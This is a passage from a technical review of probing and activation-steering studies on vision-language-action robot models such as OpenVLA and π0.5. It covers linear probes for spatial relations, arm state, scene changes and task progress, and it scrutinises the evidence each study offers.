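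After a first failure, ProbeAct pushes the hand back and lets the policy try again. After a second failure in the same area, it places a spherical zone of radius r around the location c of the failed grasp. The function

B(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r²

is positive while the hand's position x is outside the zone. ProbeAct then adds the smallest correction to the commanded movement u that satisfies

∇B(x) · u ≥ −γB(x)

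where the constant γ sets how quickly the hand may approach the boundary. Take a zone with a radius of 8 centimetres, a hand 10 centimetres from its centre and γ = 1. A command to move 5 centimetres straight towards the centre becomes a movement of 1.8 centimetres. Sideways movement stays as it was.

This formula includes the position where the grasp failed, but not the probe's estimate of the object's position. It keeps the hand away from the old spot, but the policy still has to find the object. The probe helps detect the failure and decide when to remove the zone, and after a drop ProbeAct also directs the hand back to the original target. The detector for a fully closed gripper doesn't need a probe. Zhang and colleagues do not test a version without the probe, so it is unknown how much the position estimates contribute to the gain.

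Success on LIBERO-plus rose moderately, from 69.6 to 74.1 percent. The gains were larger when the robot started in an unusual pose (31.9 to 40.3 percent), the camera changed (56.4 to 63.8 percent) or the layout changed (74.2 to 80.9 percent). A version of OpenVLA-OFT already trained on such changes improved from 28.0 to 32.2 percent on unusual starting poses.

ProbeAct may also cause some failures. On altered versions of the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the paper lists 1,643 tasks that the robot completed with and without ProbeAct, 151 that it completed only with ProbeAct, and 724 that it never completed. These add up to 2,518, but the paper gives a total of 2,591. The robot probably completed the other 73 only without ProbeAct. If so, the net gain on this suite was 78 tasks, or 3 percentage points.

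The paper calls the method "training-free" because the policy's weights stay fixed. The probe still needs training on labelled positions.

### Swapped captions

Much of the evidence on relations comes from vision-language models, and no experiment in this part or the next tests a robot policy.

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, ran the most direct test of swapped roles, but only on text. They examined the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches captions with images. In their first experiment, they changed the relation word in each caption, for example from "A cup is on a table" to "A cup is beneath a table". They then tested whether a linear probe trained on the original captions could identify the new relation from 16 options. The score is the probe's accuracy minus the chance level of 1/16, so the maximum is +0.938.

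| What the probe reads | Score |
|---|---|
| Tokens of the relation word itself | +0.930 |
| Counts of the words in the caption | +0.372 |
| Average of all the caption's tokens | +0.093 |
| Final token, which CLIP uses as its summary | +0.070 |

The score of +0.930 shows little more than that the tokens for "beneath" and "on" are distinguishable. The low scores are more informative, since a simple word count preserves far more about the relation than CLIP's summary does. Part of the loss comes from compressing captions of up to five sentences into one vector. When only the edited sentence was used, the summary scored +0.487 and the average +0.702, but the word count scored +0.938.

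The second experiment swapped the objects in each caption, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat". Garg and Shani used 1,280 single-sentence captions, 80 for each relation, and trained a probe to separate the originals from the swapped versions. A word count scores exactly 0.500 because both versions contain the same words. The probe on CLIP's summary scored 0.574, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.535 to 0.610. Leaving out "near", "beside" and "next to", for which a swap hardly changes the meaning, lowered the score to 0.554.

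Even this small advantage may overstate how well CLIP encodes roles. Real captions usually describe plausible scenes, so the probe may have learned that cups stand on tables rather than the reverse. A stricter test would use pairs of objects that are equally plausible in either role, such as a red block and a blue block.

CLIP's weakness may not apply to all models of its type. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) reports that small models trained on artificial scenes learned left and right and applied them to pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. Training on ordinary captions may do little to make a model encode which object is where. VLA models also differ from CLIP's text encoder in that their backbones keep a separate vector for every token, so later layers can still use the vector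 for "bowl".

### Relations in pictures

Experiments with images are more informative about such models. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that these models add a linear code for an object's location to the activations of the word that names it. Comparing two moving objects requires this kind of link between an object and its position. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes two mechanisms that work in parallel. The language model's middle layers represent relations independently of what the objects are, while the vision encoder provides layout information, which has more influence on the answers.

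In the broadest test so far, *SpatialProbe*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined 18 vision-language models on simulated tabletop scenes with a robot arm. They trained linear probes for left or right, near or far, and above or below, then tested them on objects that did not appear in the training questions. These relations stayed readable from the image tokens through to the last token before the model's reply. Whether two blocks would fit together was much harder to read, and that information did not reach the object's name in the question.

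Yang and colleagues also described an object's movement in words, without showing the result, and tested whether a probe could decode the object's new position. As a control, they applied the same movement to a different object, which should leave the answer unchanged. A model that registered only "something moves left" would fail this control, so the test requires the model to link the movement to the right object, though it does not reverse the two roles in a relation. To test whether the models use position to answer, they shifted the activations towards those typical of a different answer and compared the effect with that of random changes of equal size. They conclude that the models do use it.

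Zhou's study of construction hazards used pairs of images showing a worker near an excavator or far from it. In Qwen2.5-VL, probes in the vision encoder reached an AUROC of at most about 0.70. The score rose through the language model and peaked at 0.82 in layer 21 of 28. This is some evidence that the language model made nearness easier to read, as one would expect, since a linear probe cannot compute nearness from positions alone.

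The probe may have relied partly on cues other than distance. When asked directly, Qwen confirmed that a worker was visible in 68.7 percent of the near images but only 54.6 percent of the far ones, so a probe could beat chance by detecting how noticeable the worker was. The far worker may also have stood closer to the edge of the picture on average, in which case the probe could have used the worker's position in the picture instead of the distance. The probe did little better than chance on a set of 140 unedited photographs (AUROC 0.521), although probes for the presence of a worker and an excavator still worked on them in at least 96 percent of cases.

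Zhou then intervened on Qwen to see what its hazard warnings depended on, measuring the gap between near and far images in how strongly the model favoured the answer "hazard". Switching off the eight attention heads most closely associated with the relation narrowed this gap by only about 11 percent. Swapping the final token's activations between the two images at layer 26 reversed the gap, but this does not isolate the relation, because by that layer the token probably contains the answer as well.

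Changing the images was more informative than changing the activations. Adding a worker far from the excavator raised Qwen's hazard score by 1.48, and moving the same worker close to the machine raised it by a further 0.62. Proximity therefore affected the answer, but less than the presence of both objects did. These tests could not show whether the model distinguishes the objects' roles in the relation, because nearness is symmetric.

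### What researchers have tested on robot policies

No published study appears to have trained a relation probe on a VLA model and tested it with the objects' roles swapped, though several come close.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) probed OpenVLA-OFT for the positions of a white mug and a yellow-and-white mug. They recorded 788 states from 50 layouts of a single LIBERO task and tested the probes on held-out episodes. R² was 0.78 and 0.58 for the two mugs along one horizontal axis, 0.87 and 0.81 along the other, and about 0.96 for height.

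Each mug has its own probe, so these readings show which object is where, unlike ProbeAct's unnamed points. Subtracting one mug's reading from the other's would show which mug is further along an axis. If both mugs' positions varied equally and the errors were independent, the values 0.78 and 0.58 would give an R² of about 0.68 for the difference. Jeong and colleagues did not test this comparison or apply the probes to other objects. Some of the accuracy may come from the hand's position, which OpenVLA-OFT receives as an input, because a mug in the gripper moves with the hand.

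They cite Bhardwaj and colleagues as an earlier example of probing for the current state, but that experiment measured progress through a task, not relations between objects. The probes in *Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recover depth, object outlines and matching points between two camera views. The "relations" in the title are similarities between parts of the images.

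Outside manipulation, *GraphPilot* (2025) probes a language-guided driving model, LMDrive, for 11 relations in traffic scenes. Training the model with explicit descriptions of these relations made them easier to decode later without the descriptions. *STAGE* (2026) tests embodied agents with instructions that identify the target only by a relation. A probe recovered the target in all 180 test pairs, compared with 59 percent from the language alone and 66 percent with shuffled images. The result therefore depended on the correct image, but the probe only had to identify one object, not the order of two objects. The agent's decoded action hardly changed with the target.

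Robots often fail to follow spatial instructions, which is a reason to run the missing test of whether their models represent spatial relations. *Nouns, Not Modifiers* reports that OpenVLA reached for the right can in 90 percent of trials when the instruction named it, but in 15 percent when it asked for the one on the left and 80 percent when it asked for the one on the right. The left and right results together are about what a model would get by guessing with a strong preference for the right. In *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026), three VLA models on a real robot followed spatial instructions in 67.5 to 73.3 percent of trials when training had included the same combination of concept and objects. For new combinations of familiar concepts and objects, success fell to between 40.7 and 52.0 percent. These failures could mean that the models do not represent the relation,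 or that they represent it but do not act on it.

A test in which the two objects trade places could help separate the two explanations. The arm, the two locations and the instruction would have to stay the same, and the instruction could not mention the arrangement. Otherwise a probe could detect the swap without decoding the relation.

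## Arm and gripper states, and steering along probe directions

The robot's arm is easier to study than the objects around it because every recording includes the arm's true position, and researchers can see immediately whether an edit to the activations makes the arm move differently. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained linear probes on OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 to predict the position and orientation of the robot's hand, whether the gripper is open, and which movement comes next. They also used the weights of such probes to steer π0.5.

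### Observability and controllability

Buurmeijer and colleagues take their two main terms from control engineering, where a system is observable if its outputs are enough to work out its internal state, and controllable if its inputs can bring it to any desired state. They apply the terms to features, meaning quantities that describe the robot's state or action, such as the height of the hand. A feature is observable at a layer if a linear probe can predict it from that layer's activations and a small change to the activations changes the prediction only slightly. It is controllable if adding a vector to the activations can bring it into a chosen range.

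Linear probes meet part of these definitions automatically. A small change to the activations can shift the prediction Wx + b by at most the size of the change times the length of W. As long as W is not zero, researchers can also give the prediction any value they choose by adding a suitable vector to the activations, but only an experiment can show whether the arm will move accordingly.

### What the probes recovered

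The probes predicted the hand's position with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00 and its orientation with an R² of 0.53 to 0.99. They detected almost perfectly whether the gripper was open or closed, which is simpler than grasped(bowl_1) because it doesn't include what the gripper is holding. Scores for the intended action were lower, and lower still on recordings from real robots.

A probe with an R² of 0.81 has a typical error of √0.19, or 44 percent of the standard deviation. If the hand's height has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the probe is typically off by 2.2 centimetres. The worst orientation probe, with an R² of 0.53, has a typical error of 69 percent of the standard deviation, so it gives only a rough estimate.

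Actions may be harder to predict for reasons that have little to do with the models. The action labels come from the datasets, and two people steering a robot from the same position may move it differently. Each movement is also a small change between moments, so a slight tremor of the operator's hand affects the movement more than it affects the arm's position. In π0 and π0.5, the action expert also helps choose the movement, but the probes read only the backbone.

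### Position copied from the input

Three of the four models receive the robot's state as input, but only two receive it in the part that the probes read. The code that prepares the prompts (copied in Hugging Face's *pi0 / src /openpi /models /tokenizer.py*) sorts each number in the state into one of 256 bins between −1 and 1, then writes the bin numbers into the prompt after the word "State". π0-FAST always gets this text, and π0.5 gets it whenever the calling program supplies the state.

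The prompt gives the position to within half a bin, or 0.2 percent of the full range. In LIBERO, the state in the prompt covers the same quantities that the state probes predict, so a near-perfect probe score on π0.5 or π0-FAST is weak evidence that the model found the arm in the image.

Copying the numbers would still take some processing, because the probe's input is an average over tokens, and before the first layer this average does not preserve the order of the numbers. For example, if the bins for the two horizontal axes are 40 and 200, swapping them leaves the average of the text tokens unchanged. The backbone would have to link each number to its place in the list before a probe could read the two axes separately from this text.

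OpenVLA and π0 are the cleaner test because their backbones get the arm's position only through the cameras. The reported range covers all four models, so even these two reached at least 0.81 for position. This is evidence that a linear probe can read the position from activations computed from images. It doesn't show that the language model made the position easier to read. The arm is large and plainly visible, so a probe on the vision encoders' output might do just as well.

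Buurmeijer and colleagues trained probes on every layer and report the best score, which does not by itself show whether the position is easier to read from deeper layers.

If the team chose the 10 percent of frames held out for testing at random, nearly every test frame would have an adjacent frame in the training data, since the chance that both neighbours were also held out is only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. A linear probe could not memorise hundreds of thousands of frames, but it could learn peculiarities of particular episodes, because LIBERO has only 1,693 successful demonstrations and a probe on OpenVLA has 4,096 weights. Unless the split kept whole episodes together, it is safest to treat the scores as estimates for new frames from familiar episodes.

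### Two versions of the OpenVLA result

The paper's conclusion about OpenVLA changed between versions. Buurmeijer and colleagues wrote in their ICML 2026 workshop abstract that action-relevant features were "poorly linearly separable" in OpenVLA but could be recovered accurately from π0.5. They attributed the difference to the models' designs. In the September 2026 version, which covers four models, they report that linear probes recover information about states and actions both from models that emit action tokens and from models with an action expert.

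The data probably explain much of the change. An earlier full version of the paper tested π0.5 on LIBERO, which has simulated and fairly uniform scenes, and OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, a collection of real-robot recordings. Any difference in results between the models could therefore have come from the datasets. The later finding that action scores fall on real-robot data fits this explanation.

The models' inputs also differed. π0.5 can receive the robot's state as text, while OpenVLA must infer it from one image. This gives π0.5 an advantage in any comparison of state probes, whether or not an action expert makes activations easier to read. Together, the two versions give little reason to think that OpenVLA's design prevents linear probes from reading the arm's state.

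### The smallest edit that changes the reading

To steer the model, Buurmeijer and colleagues look for the shortest vector u that brings the probe's prediction to a target. The prediction is W · x + b, so the edited activations have to satisfy

W · (x + u) + b = target

which is the same as

W · u = target − prediction

Any vector u has a part that points along W and a part at right angles to it. The second part makes the edit longer without affecting the prediction, so the shortest edit leaves it out and has the form u = cW for some number c. Substituting this gives c‖W‖² = target − prediction, and therefore

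u = (target − prediction) · W / ‖W‖²

This is the formula that Bhardwaj and colleagues use to shift a probe's reading.

Take a layer with only two activations, x = (2, 1), and a probe for the hand's height with W = (3, 4) and b = 0. The prediction is 3 · 2 + 4 · 1 = 10 centimetres. Suppose the hand should be at 5 centimetres. Since ‖W‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, the edit is

u = (5 − 10) · (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.6, −0.8)

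The new activations are (1.4, 0.2), and the prediction is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5. The edit has length 1. Changing only the second activation could also give a prediction of 5, but it would take an edit of length 1.25.

The user sets a range, such as "no higher than 5 centimetres". If the prediction is already within the range, u is zero and the model runs as usual. Otherwise, the edit moves the prediction to the nearer limit. By contrast, adding a fixed −0.2 · W in every frame always lowers the prediction by 5 centimetres, so a prediction of 4 centimetres would become −1. Calculating the edit takes only a few multiplications and adds about 1 percent to the model's running time.

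The team also tested how the outputs respond to fixed pushes of different strengths at single layers. In π0.5, the predicted rotation and gripper commands changed smoothly as the pushes got stronger. OpenVLA's gripper command changed less smoothly, and its rotation command did not respond reliably. Pushes worked better in early layers, which the team attribute to activation vectors getting longer in later layers. A push of length 10 changes a vector of length 100 by 10%, but a vector of length 1,000 by 1%.

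π0.5's structure suggests another possible reason. The action expert can draw on the backbone at every layer, so an edit at layer 15 leaves everything that the expert took from the first 14 layers unchanged.

### Steering with value vectors

An earlier steering method needs no labelled data. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the feed-forward block, a part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately. Its output is a weighted sum

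FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

where the vectors wᵢ, called value vectors, stay fixed after training and the weights fᵢ(x) depend on the input. OpenVLA has about 352,000 value vectors. Each belongs to the same space as the model's final output, so researchers can compute which words it would favour if it were the output. One value vector in π0-FAST favours "slow", "slowest" and "calm".

To slow the robot, Häon and colleagues choose a group of such vectors and replace their weights with a constant. If the weight of a "slow" vector would have been 0.3, setting it to 10 adds 9.7 times that vector to the block's output. The method relies on word meanings the backbone learned before robot training, while a probe's direction comes from measurements of the robot.

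The first test used OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, with ten runs per task for each setting. The hand moved 27.73 percent further on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. The effect was uneven, with standardised differences ranging from −0.091 to 1.419. The negative value presumably means that the hand moved slightly less with "fast" vectors in at least one setting. Because the test compared "fast" with "slow", it doesn't show how either differs from the unsteered model.

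A second simulation used vectors for "up". Activating them in all layers moved the hand by 0.098 on average, compared with 0.086 for the second half of the layers and 0.007 for the first half. The paper reports these displacements along the Y axis, but the vertical axis in LIBERO is normally Z, so it is unclear whether the hand went up.

For the tests on a real arm, the team fine-tuned π0-FAST on demonstrations that deliberately varied the height or speed of movement. An operator moved a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height in 75 episodes, and moved a toy seal to a plate at a slow, medium or fast speed in 120 episodes. The instructions did not mention height or speed. The team then set six value vectors to 10 and recorded ten runs per condition.

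The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths, and the "slow" vectors produced the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" vectors made little difference. Häon and colleagues also tried six randomly chosen vectors, which had little effect, so the slowing was probably not just caused by damaged activations. Adding words to the instruction worked less well than steering, but the prompts were odd, such as "slow safe place seal on blue plate". A clearer sentence might have worked better.

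In the speed test, the team computed the movements for all conditions at the same time but carried out only those of the unsteered model. The experiment shows that the model predicts smaller movements when the steering vectors are active, but not that it could complete the task with them.

The meaning of "slow" may also not be the whole cause. In one of the six "slow" vectors, four of the ten most favoured tokens are action tokens, which the model converts directly into movement. The intervention therefore raises some movement commands directly, and the experiment can't separate this from an effect of the concept. Three of the other vectors favour "safe" or "safety" rather than "slow".

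*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that interventions with a constant weight often lower task completion because they do not adapt as the scene changes. Its method keeps the value vectors but recalculates their weights at each step from the difference between the current value and the desired value, such as twice the initial height.

### Steering π0.5 during a task

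Buurmeijer and colleagues ran their first closed-loop tests, in which each steered movement changes the next camera image, on ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, with ten runs per task and method. Steering the gripper open or closed worked almost every time, and the robot still completed more than 90 percent of its tasks. Steering also kept the hand below or above its starting height nearly as instructed, with a modest drop in task success. It reliably slowed the arm but did not reliably speed it up.

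The height limits applied only to the first 15 steps and the speed limits to the first 25. A LIBERO demonstration has roughly 160 steps, so the model was unconstrained for about 90% of a typical run with a height limit and more than 80% with a speed limit. Some tasks require this freedom, because a hand that has to stay high can't reach a bowl on the table. But the success rates do not show that π0.5 can work under a constraint for a whole run.

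The later version tests π0.5 on more practical demands, in LIBERO and on a real arm of the type used for the DROID dataset.

| Task | Before steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle: desired grasp | 28% | 73% |
| Mug: grasp by the handle | 14% | 74% |
| Choice of the safe object, first task | – | 50 of 50 runs |
| Choice of the safe object, second task | – | 50 of 50 runs |

Even with no failures in 50 runs, the true failure rate in a task could be as high as about 6 percent. The probes read the arm's states and actions, so these results were possible even if π0.5 does not encode which object is dangerous. The researchers can make that judgement themselves. If the safe object is on the left, they only need an edit that makes the hand move left.

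Buurmeijer and colleagues compared their method with asking for the behaviour in the prompt and with overriding value vectors as Häon and colleagues did. These comparisons help an engineer choose a method. To learn whether the effect depends on the probe's direction, researchers would also need to push the activations equally far in random directions.

### When the arm does not follow the probe

In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from a steering method based on that of Buurmeijer and colleagues. They applied it to the backbone and action expert of both π0.5 and SmolVLA in three LIBERO suites, trying to raise or lower the hand's speed and vertical movement. Many edits had no clear effect, and edits meant to increase a quantity often changed it in the same direction as edits meant to decrease it. The researchers conclude that such features are "linearly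 decodable but not linearly steerable".

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they seem, because they measure different things. Buurmeijer and colleagues measured height during a short constrained period, while Khayatan and colleagues added up all upward and downward movement over a run. A hand that stays motionless in a high position scores high on the first measure but low on the second. An effect that is clear over 15 steps may also disappear in an average over a run, as the policy reacts to new images and corrects its course. Khayatan and colleagues also criticise the earlier method because it had to pause its intervention so that the robot could finish the task.

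Their own method, DiMaS, works in the action expert. It collects activations that accompany low and high values of a feature, such as slow and fast movements, and learns which activations in one group correspond to which in the other. During a run, it moves the current activations partway towards their counterparts, so the size and direction of the edit can differ between situations. DiMaS sped up and slowed down movements in both models, mostly without lowering success. It also changed vertical movement in π0.5, but with more failures. On LIBERO-Object, for example, with too little vertical movement, the hand could not lift objects into the basket.

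The success of DiMaS suggests that a single direction is too simple, at least in the action expert. Jeong and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They argue that the best steering direction generally depends on the robot's current state, because the same change in a movement has different effects in different places. For example, a command to move down 2 centimetres lowers a hand in free air but not one already touching the table. Their experiments on OpenVLA-OFT also suggest a limit to steering, which changed the arm's path and pace but not which object the arm approached.

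All three steering studies found it easier to reduce a quantity than to increase it. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few fast movements, and cite the earlier value-vector results as consistent with their own. But a shortage of fast movements does not explain the value-vector results well, because a third of the seal demonstrations were fast. Häon and colleagues suggest instead that the model may already treat its unsteered movements as fast and high.

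### Current height or next movement

Successful steering shows that a direction in the activations can affect behaviour, but not that the unsteered policy relies on the quantity the probe was trained to predict. The direction may encode a different quantity that usually changes with that one.

Height provides a useful example. Suppose a policy uses an estimate of the hand's current height to decide how far to move:

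upward movement = 0.5 · (desired height − estimated height)

Suppose a policy moves the hand half the remaining distance to a desired height. If the desired height is 20 centimetres and the hand is at 12, the hand moves up by 4 centimetres. If an edit raises the policy's estimate of the hand's height to 17 centimetres, the hand moves up by only 1.5 centimetres, because the estimated distance to the goal is smaller. In a policy that used the direction in this way, raising the height estimate would therefore leave the hand lower than it would have been without the edit.

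In the LIBERO tests, the arm went higher when Buurmeijer and colleagues steered towards a high position. The direction therefore seems to act more like a goal or a movement command than an estimate of where the hand is. The labels would not distinguish these, because in recordings a hand that is moving up is often already high. Researchers could train the probe on frames in which the hand's height and its next vertical movement are unrelated, then check which way the arm moves when steering raises the probe's reading. Removing the direction from unsteered runs would test whether the robot needs it.

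## Predicting scene changes, task progress and success

The probes described so far detect the current state, such as where the hand is or whether the gripper is open. Researchers have also trained probes to predict how the scene is about to change, how much of the task remains and whether the attempt will succeed, which an operator would also like to know. A good score suggests that the model anticipates events, but events on a simulated table are easy to anticipate because the robot does the same few tasks in much the same way. A probe that recognises the current point in the routine can also predict what usually follows.

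### Changes in OpenVLA's scene embedding

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues looked for a world model in OpenVLA, meaning internal information about how the surroundings change from one moment to the next. They used 400 LIBERO episodes, 100 from each suite, with 66,931 steps in total. For each step t, they averaged the embeddings of all image patches into one vector e(t). The probes had to predict the change

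Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

for K = 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. An average episode has 167 steps, so the longest horizon covers about a fifth of it. The team chose the change as the target because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a probe for the later embedding could score well by copying the present one.

The probes read averaged activations from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30. The team trained them on the first 70 percent of the data and tested them on the last 15 percent. These are the R² values of the best probe for each suite and horizon:

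| Suite | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The best probes for one-step predictions all used layer 7, and the best for 10 and 30 steps used layer 15 or 22. Probes on layer 30 did worse. Linear probes beat small neural networks in 42 of 48 comparisons, and the networks never did significantly better, although 400 episodes may be too few to train them well.

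An early checkpoint of OpenVLA showed little sign of a world model. Probes on its activations sometimes did worse than probes on the embeddings alone. The activations' advantage over the embeddings was also smaller in versions fine-tuned on LIBERO than in the original OpenVLA. Molinari and colleagues conclude that broad pretraining builds the world model. But the advantage does not seem to grow with skill at these tasks, since it was smaller in the versions trained for them.

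### Whether this is a world model

Some of the rise in R² with the horizon would appear without any forecasting. The target contains −e(t), so the present embedding already predicts part of it. If a value is far above its average now, it will probably be lower later. For a single number with the same spread at both times and a correlation of ρ between them, the best linear guess from the present value alone has

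R² = (1 − ρ) / 2

The value is 0.05 when ρ is 0.9, and it rises to 0.5 as the two moments move apart and ρ falls to 0. A score of 0.62 at 30 steps is therefore less impressive than it looks.

As their main control for this problem, the team trained the same kinds of probe on the embeddings e(t), which benefit equally from it. The probes with access to activations did better in every suite and at every horizon, and the team concludes from this that OpenVLA "encodes an internal world model".

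However, the comparison gives the activations an advantage, because in 12 of the 16 cases in the table the winning probe received the baseline's embeddings as well as the activations. The clearest evidence comes from the other four winning probes, which used only the activations. Three of these predict one step ahead, with R² between 0.09 and 0.14, and the fourth predicts three steps ahead on LIBERO-Long.

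Averaging the patches also puts the embeddings at a disadvantage. Before layer 7, attention can copy information about a patch's surroundings into its vector, so some of the layout survives averaging. The baseline averages the patches before attention can do this. The activations may therefore do better because they preserve more of the present scene. That would support the claim that the model makes facts easier to read, but not the claim that it forecasts.

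A probe can also predict much of the change from the robot's next movement, because the arm is usually the largest thing that moves. If the activations encode a movement to the left, a probe can predict an image with the arm further left, even if they encode nothing about what will happen to the bowl. The averaged target doesn't separate the bowl's movement from the arm's.

The probes may not have been able to detect the movement the model chose. The team's description suggests that they averaged activations only over the image patches. If so, those activations contained nothing about the instruction, because it comes later in OpenVLA's input. The probes would then have predicted what usually follows such an image, regardless of the instruction.

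Molinari and colleagues add a theorem to show that future states should be recoverable from activations. It assumes that the robot always follows the same policy, so the present embedding determines the next one. With enough data and enough suitable features, a linear readout can then predict the future to any desired accuracy. The proof does not depend on the features coming from OpenVLA, so any sufficiently rich description of the present can predict the future under a fixed policy. A world model should also predict what would happen if the robot acted differently.

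### Predicting the outcome of any movement

Jeong and colleagues build this requirement into their definition. Their probe has to predict the outcome of any candidate sequence of actions, including sequences that the policy would not choose:

ψ(F_u(x)) = ⟨λ(x), γ(u)⟩

Here x is the physical state of the robot and the objects, u is the candidate sequence of actions, and F_u(x) is the state after the robot has carried it out. ψ picks one quantity from a state, such as the height of a mug, so the left side is that quantity after the movement. On the right, λ(x) is the model's activation vector before the movement, γ(u) is a list of weights computed from the actions alone, and the angle brackets denote their dot product. Unlike an ordinary probe, which has one fixed list of weights, this probe applies a different list to the same activations for each candidate sequence.

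Their simplest example is a vehicle with sideways position p and heading θ. If it drives a distance d without turning, its sideways position changes by θ · d. Turning along the way adds a drift c that depends only on the actions. The new sideways position is

p · 1 + θ · d + 1 · c

so λ(x) is (p, θ, 1) and γ(u) is (1, d, c). Suppose the vehicle starts at p = 0 and drives 2 metres straight ahead. With a heading of 0.1 it ends up 0.2 metres to one side, and with a heading of −0.1 it ends up 0.2 metres to the other. The same action has opposite effects, and the formula captures this because λ(x) contains the heading.

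Jeong and colleagues prove that for a broad class of physical systems, any finite set of quantities and any permitted error, some λ and γ satisfy the formula to within that error. The proof constructs λ from the equations of motion and does not show what a neural network learns from demonstrations. They acknowledge that they do not assume a trained model's activations match their construction. The vector λ may also have to be very long. The theorem also requires a certain series expansion to describe the motion well, which it may not do when a gripper suddenly hits a mug.

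Whether a trained model comes close is a question for experiments. The team used the LIBERO task with two mugs in which they had also probed OpenVLA-OFT for the mugs' current positions. At 404 states, they had the simulator carry out 32 different candidate sequences of eight actions each, about 0.4 seconds of movement. The probe received a compressed version of the activations from which OpenVLA-OFT computes its actions, together with a summary of the candidate sequence. The team compared it with a simpler probe that assumes a given movement has the same effect in every state. These are the R² values for the change in each mug's position, on held-out episodes:

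| Quantity | Same effect in every state | Effect depends on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| White mug, first horizontal axis | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| White mug, second horizontal axis | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| White mug, height | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, first horizontal axis | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, second horizontal axis | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.86 | 0.92 |

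This is better evidence of forecasting than the scene-change experiment. The robot tried 32 different movements from the same state, so a probe could not succeed by decoding the one movement OpenVLA-OFT had planned. Nonlinear probes improved R² by at most 0.03.

Most of the accuracy, though, comes from giving the probe the movement as input. The simpler probe scores 0.80 to 0.95, and letting the movement's effect depend on the activations adds 0.05 on average. Much of this gain might come from information about which mug the robot is holding. A held mug moves with the hand while a mug on the table stays where it is, so a probe that reads this information can predict most changes over 0.4 seconds. The experiment covers one task and one instruction, and it does not show whether the activations contain information about less obvious outcomes, such as a mug tipping over.

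The team also used the probe for steering, and the results bear on whether a height probe detects the hand's current height or its next movement. For each direction, they compared a strong push with an equally strong push the opposite way. Pushing along the direction of an ordinary probe for current height left the hand 4.2 millimetres lower, the reverse of what the probe's reading would suggest. They then used the action-dependent probe and the part of OpenVLA-OFT that turns activations into movements to calculate which edit should raise the hand. This edit raised it by 9.8 millimetres, compared with 0.6 for random directions. The calculation selects activations that produce upward movements, so its success does not show that OpenVLA-OFT uses a forecast to choose actions.

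Some developers train robot models to predict future images as well as actions, but *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports that the part of the network that produces actions makes only weak use of the predictive information. To address this, the paper adds layers that convert the information into a form more useful for action.

### How a stopwatch can imitate progress

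Task progress is simpler to forecast. Researchers usually define it as the share of the run that remains, 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of the run. This label falls from 1 to 0, and calculating it requires only a recording of a successful run.

A stopwatch can do this well without any information about the task. If the average run has μ steps, it predicts 1 − t/μ. In a run that is longer or shorter than average by a share d, the error grows steadily from 0 to d. The mean squared error is d²/3, and the variance of the label is 1/12, so

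R² = 1 − 4d²

| Typical difference from the average length | R² of the stopwatch |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.99 |
| 11% | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.75 |

The same thing happens with the phases of a grasp. If the gripper closes on the bowl at steps 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 in five runs of 160 steps, the rule "the robot holds the bowl from step 80 onwards" is wrong in only 30 of the 800 frames, so it is 96 percent accurate. If the fingers close beside the bowl in a sixth run, the rule is wrong for the whole second half of that run.

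The VLA models in these experiments don't receive elapsed time as an input, but the arm's position is a good substitute. In successful demonstrations the arm follows much the same route each time, so an arm above the plate nearly always means that the run is almost over. A probe that relies on the arm's position would therefore predict the same progress even if the gripper arrived empty.

### Progress in π0.5

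In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested progress probes on a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on VLABench, a simulated benchmark, with ten tasks and 500 demonstrations per task. A linear probe at layer 0 of the backbone reached an R² of 0.95. By the formula above, a predictor using only elapsed time would do as well if run lengths typically differed from the average by 11 percent. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not include that baseline, and they acknowledge that their definition of progress mixes elapsed time with real completion of the task.

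With 50 training episodes of a single task, a linear probe for task progress on π0.5's embeddings reached an R² of 0.81 on new episodes, while a probe on the raw observations failed, with an R² of about −2,600. This shows that a linear probe needs processed images, but not that π0.5 has to do the processing. Progress was already readable from the early layers of the vision encoder.

Transfer to new tasks was uneven. With three training tasks, the average R² on the remaining tasks was about 0.37, and adding more tasks barely raised it. The best combinations reached 0.85. Even good transfer would be hard to interpret without knowing how long the runs were, because a predictor that only tracked elapsed time would also transfer between tasks that take equally long.

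The team then changed the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", but kept the picture the same. A robot carrying the pear has made progress on the first instruction but not the second. The probe's output hardly changed, so it probably depended only on the picture.

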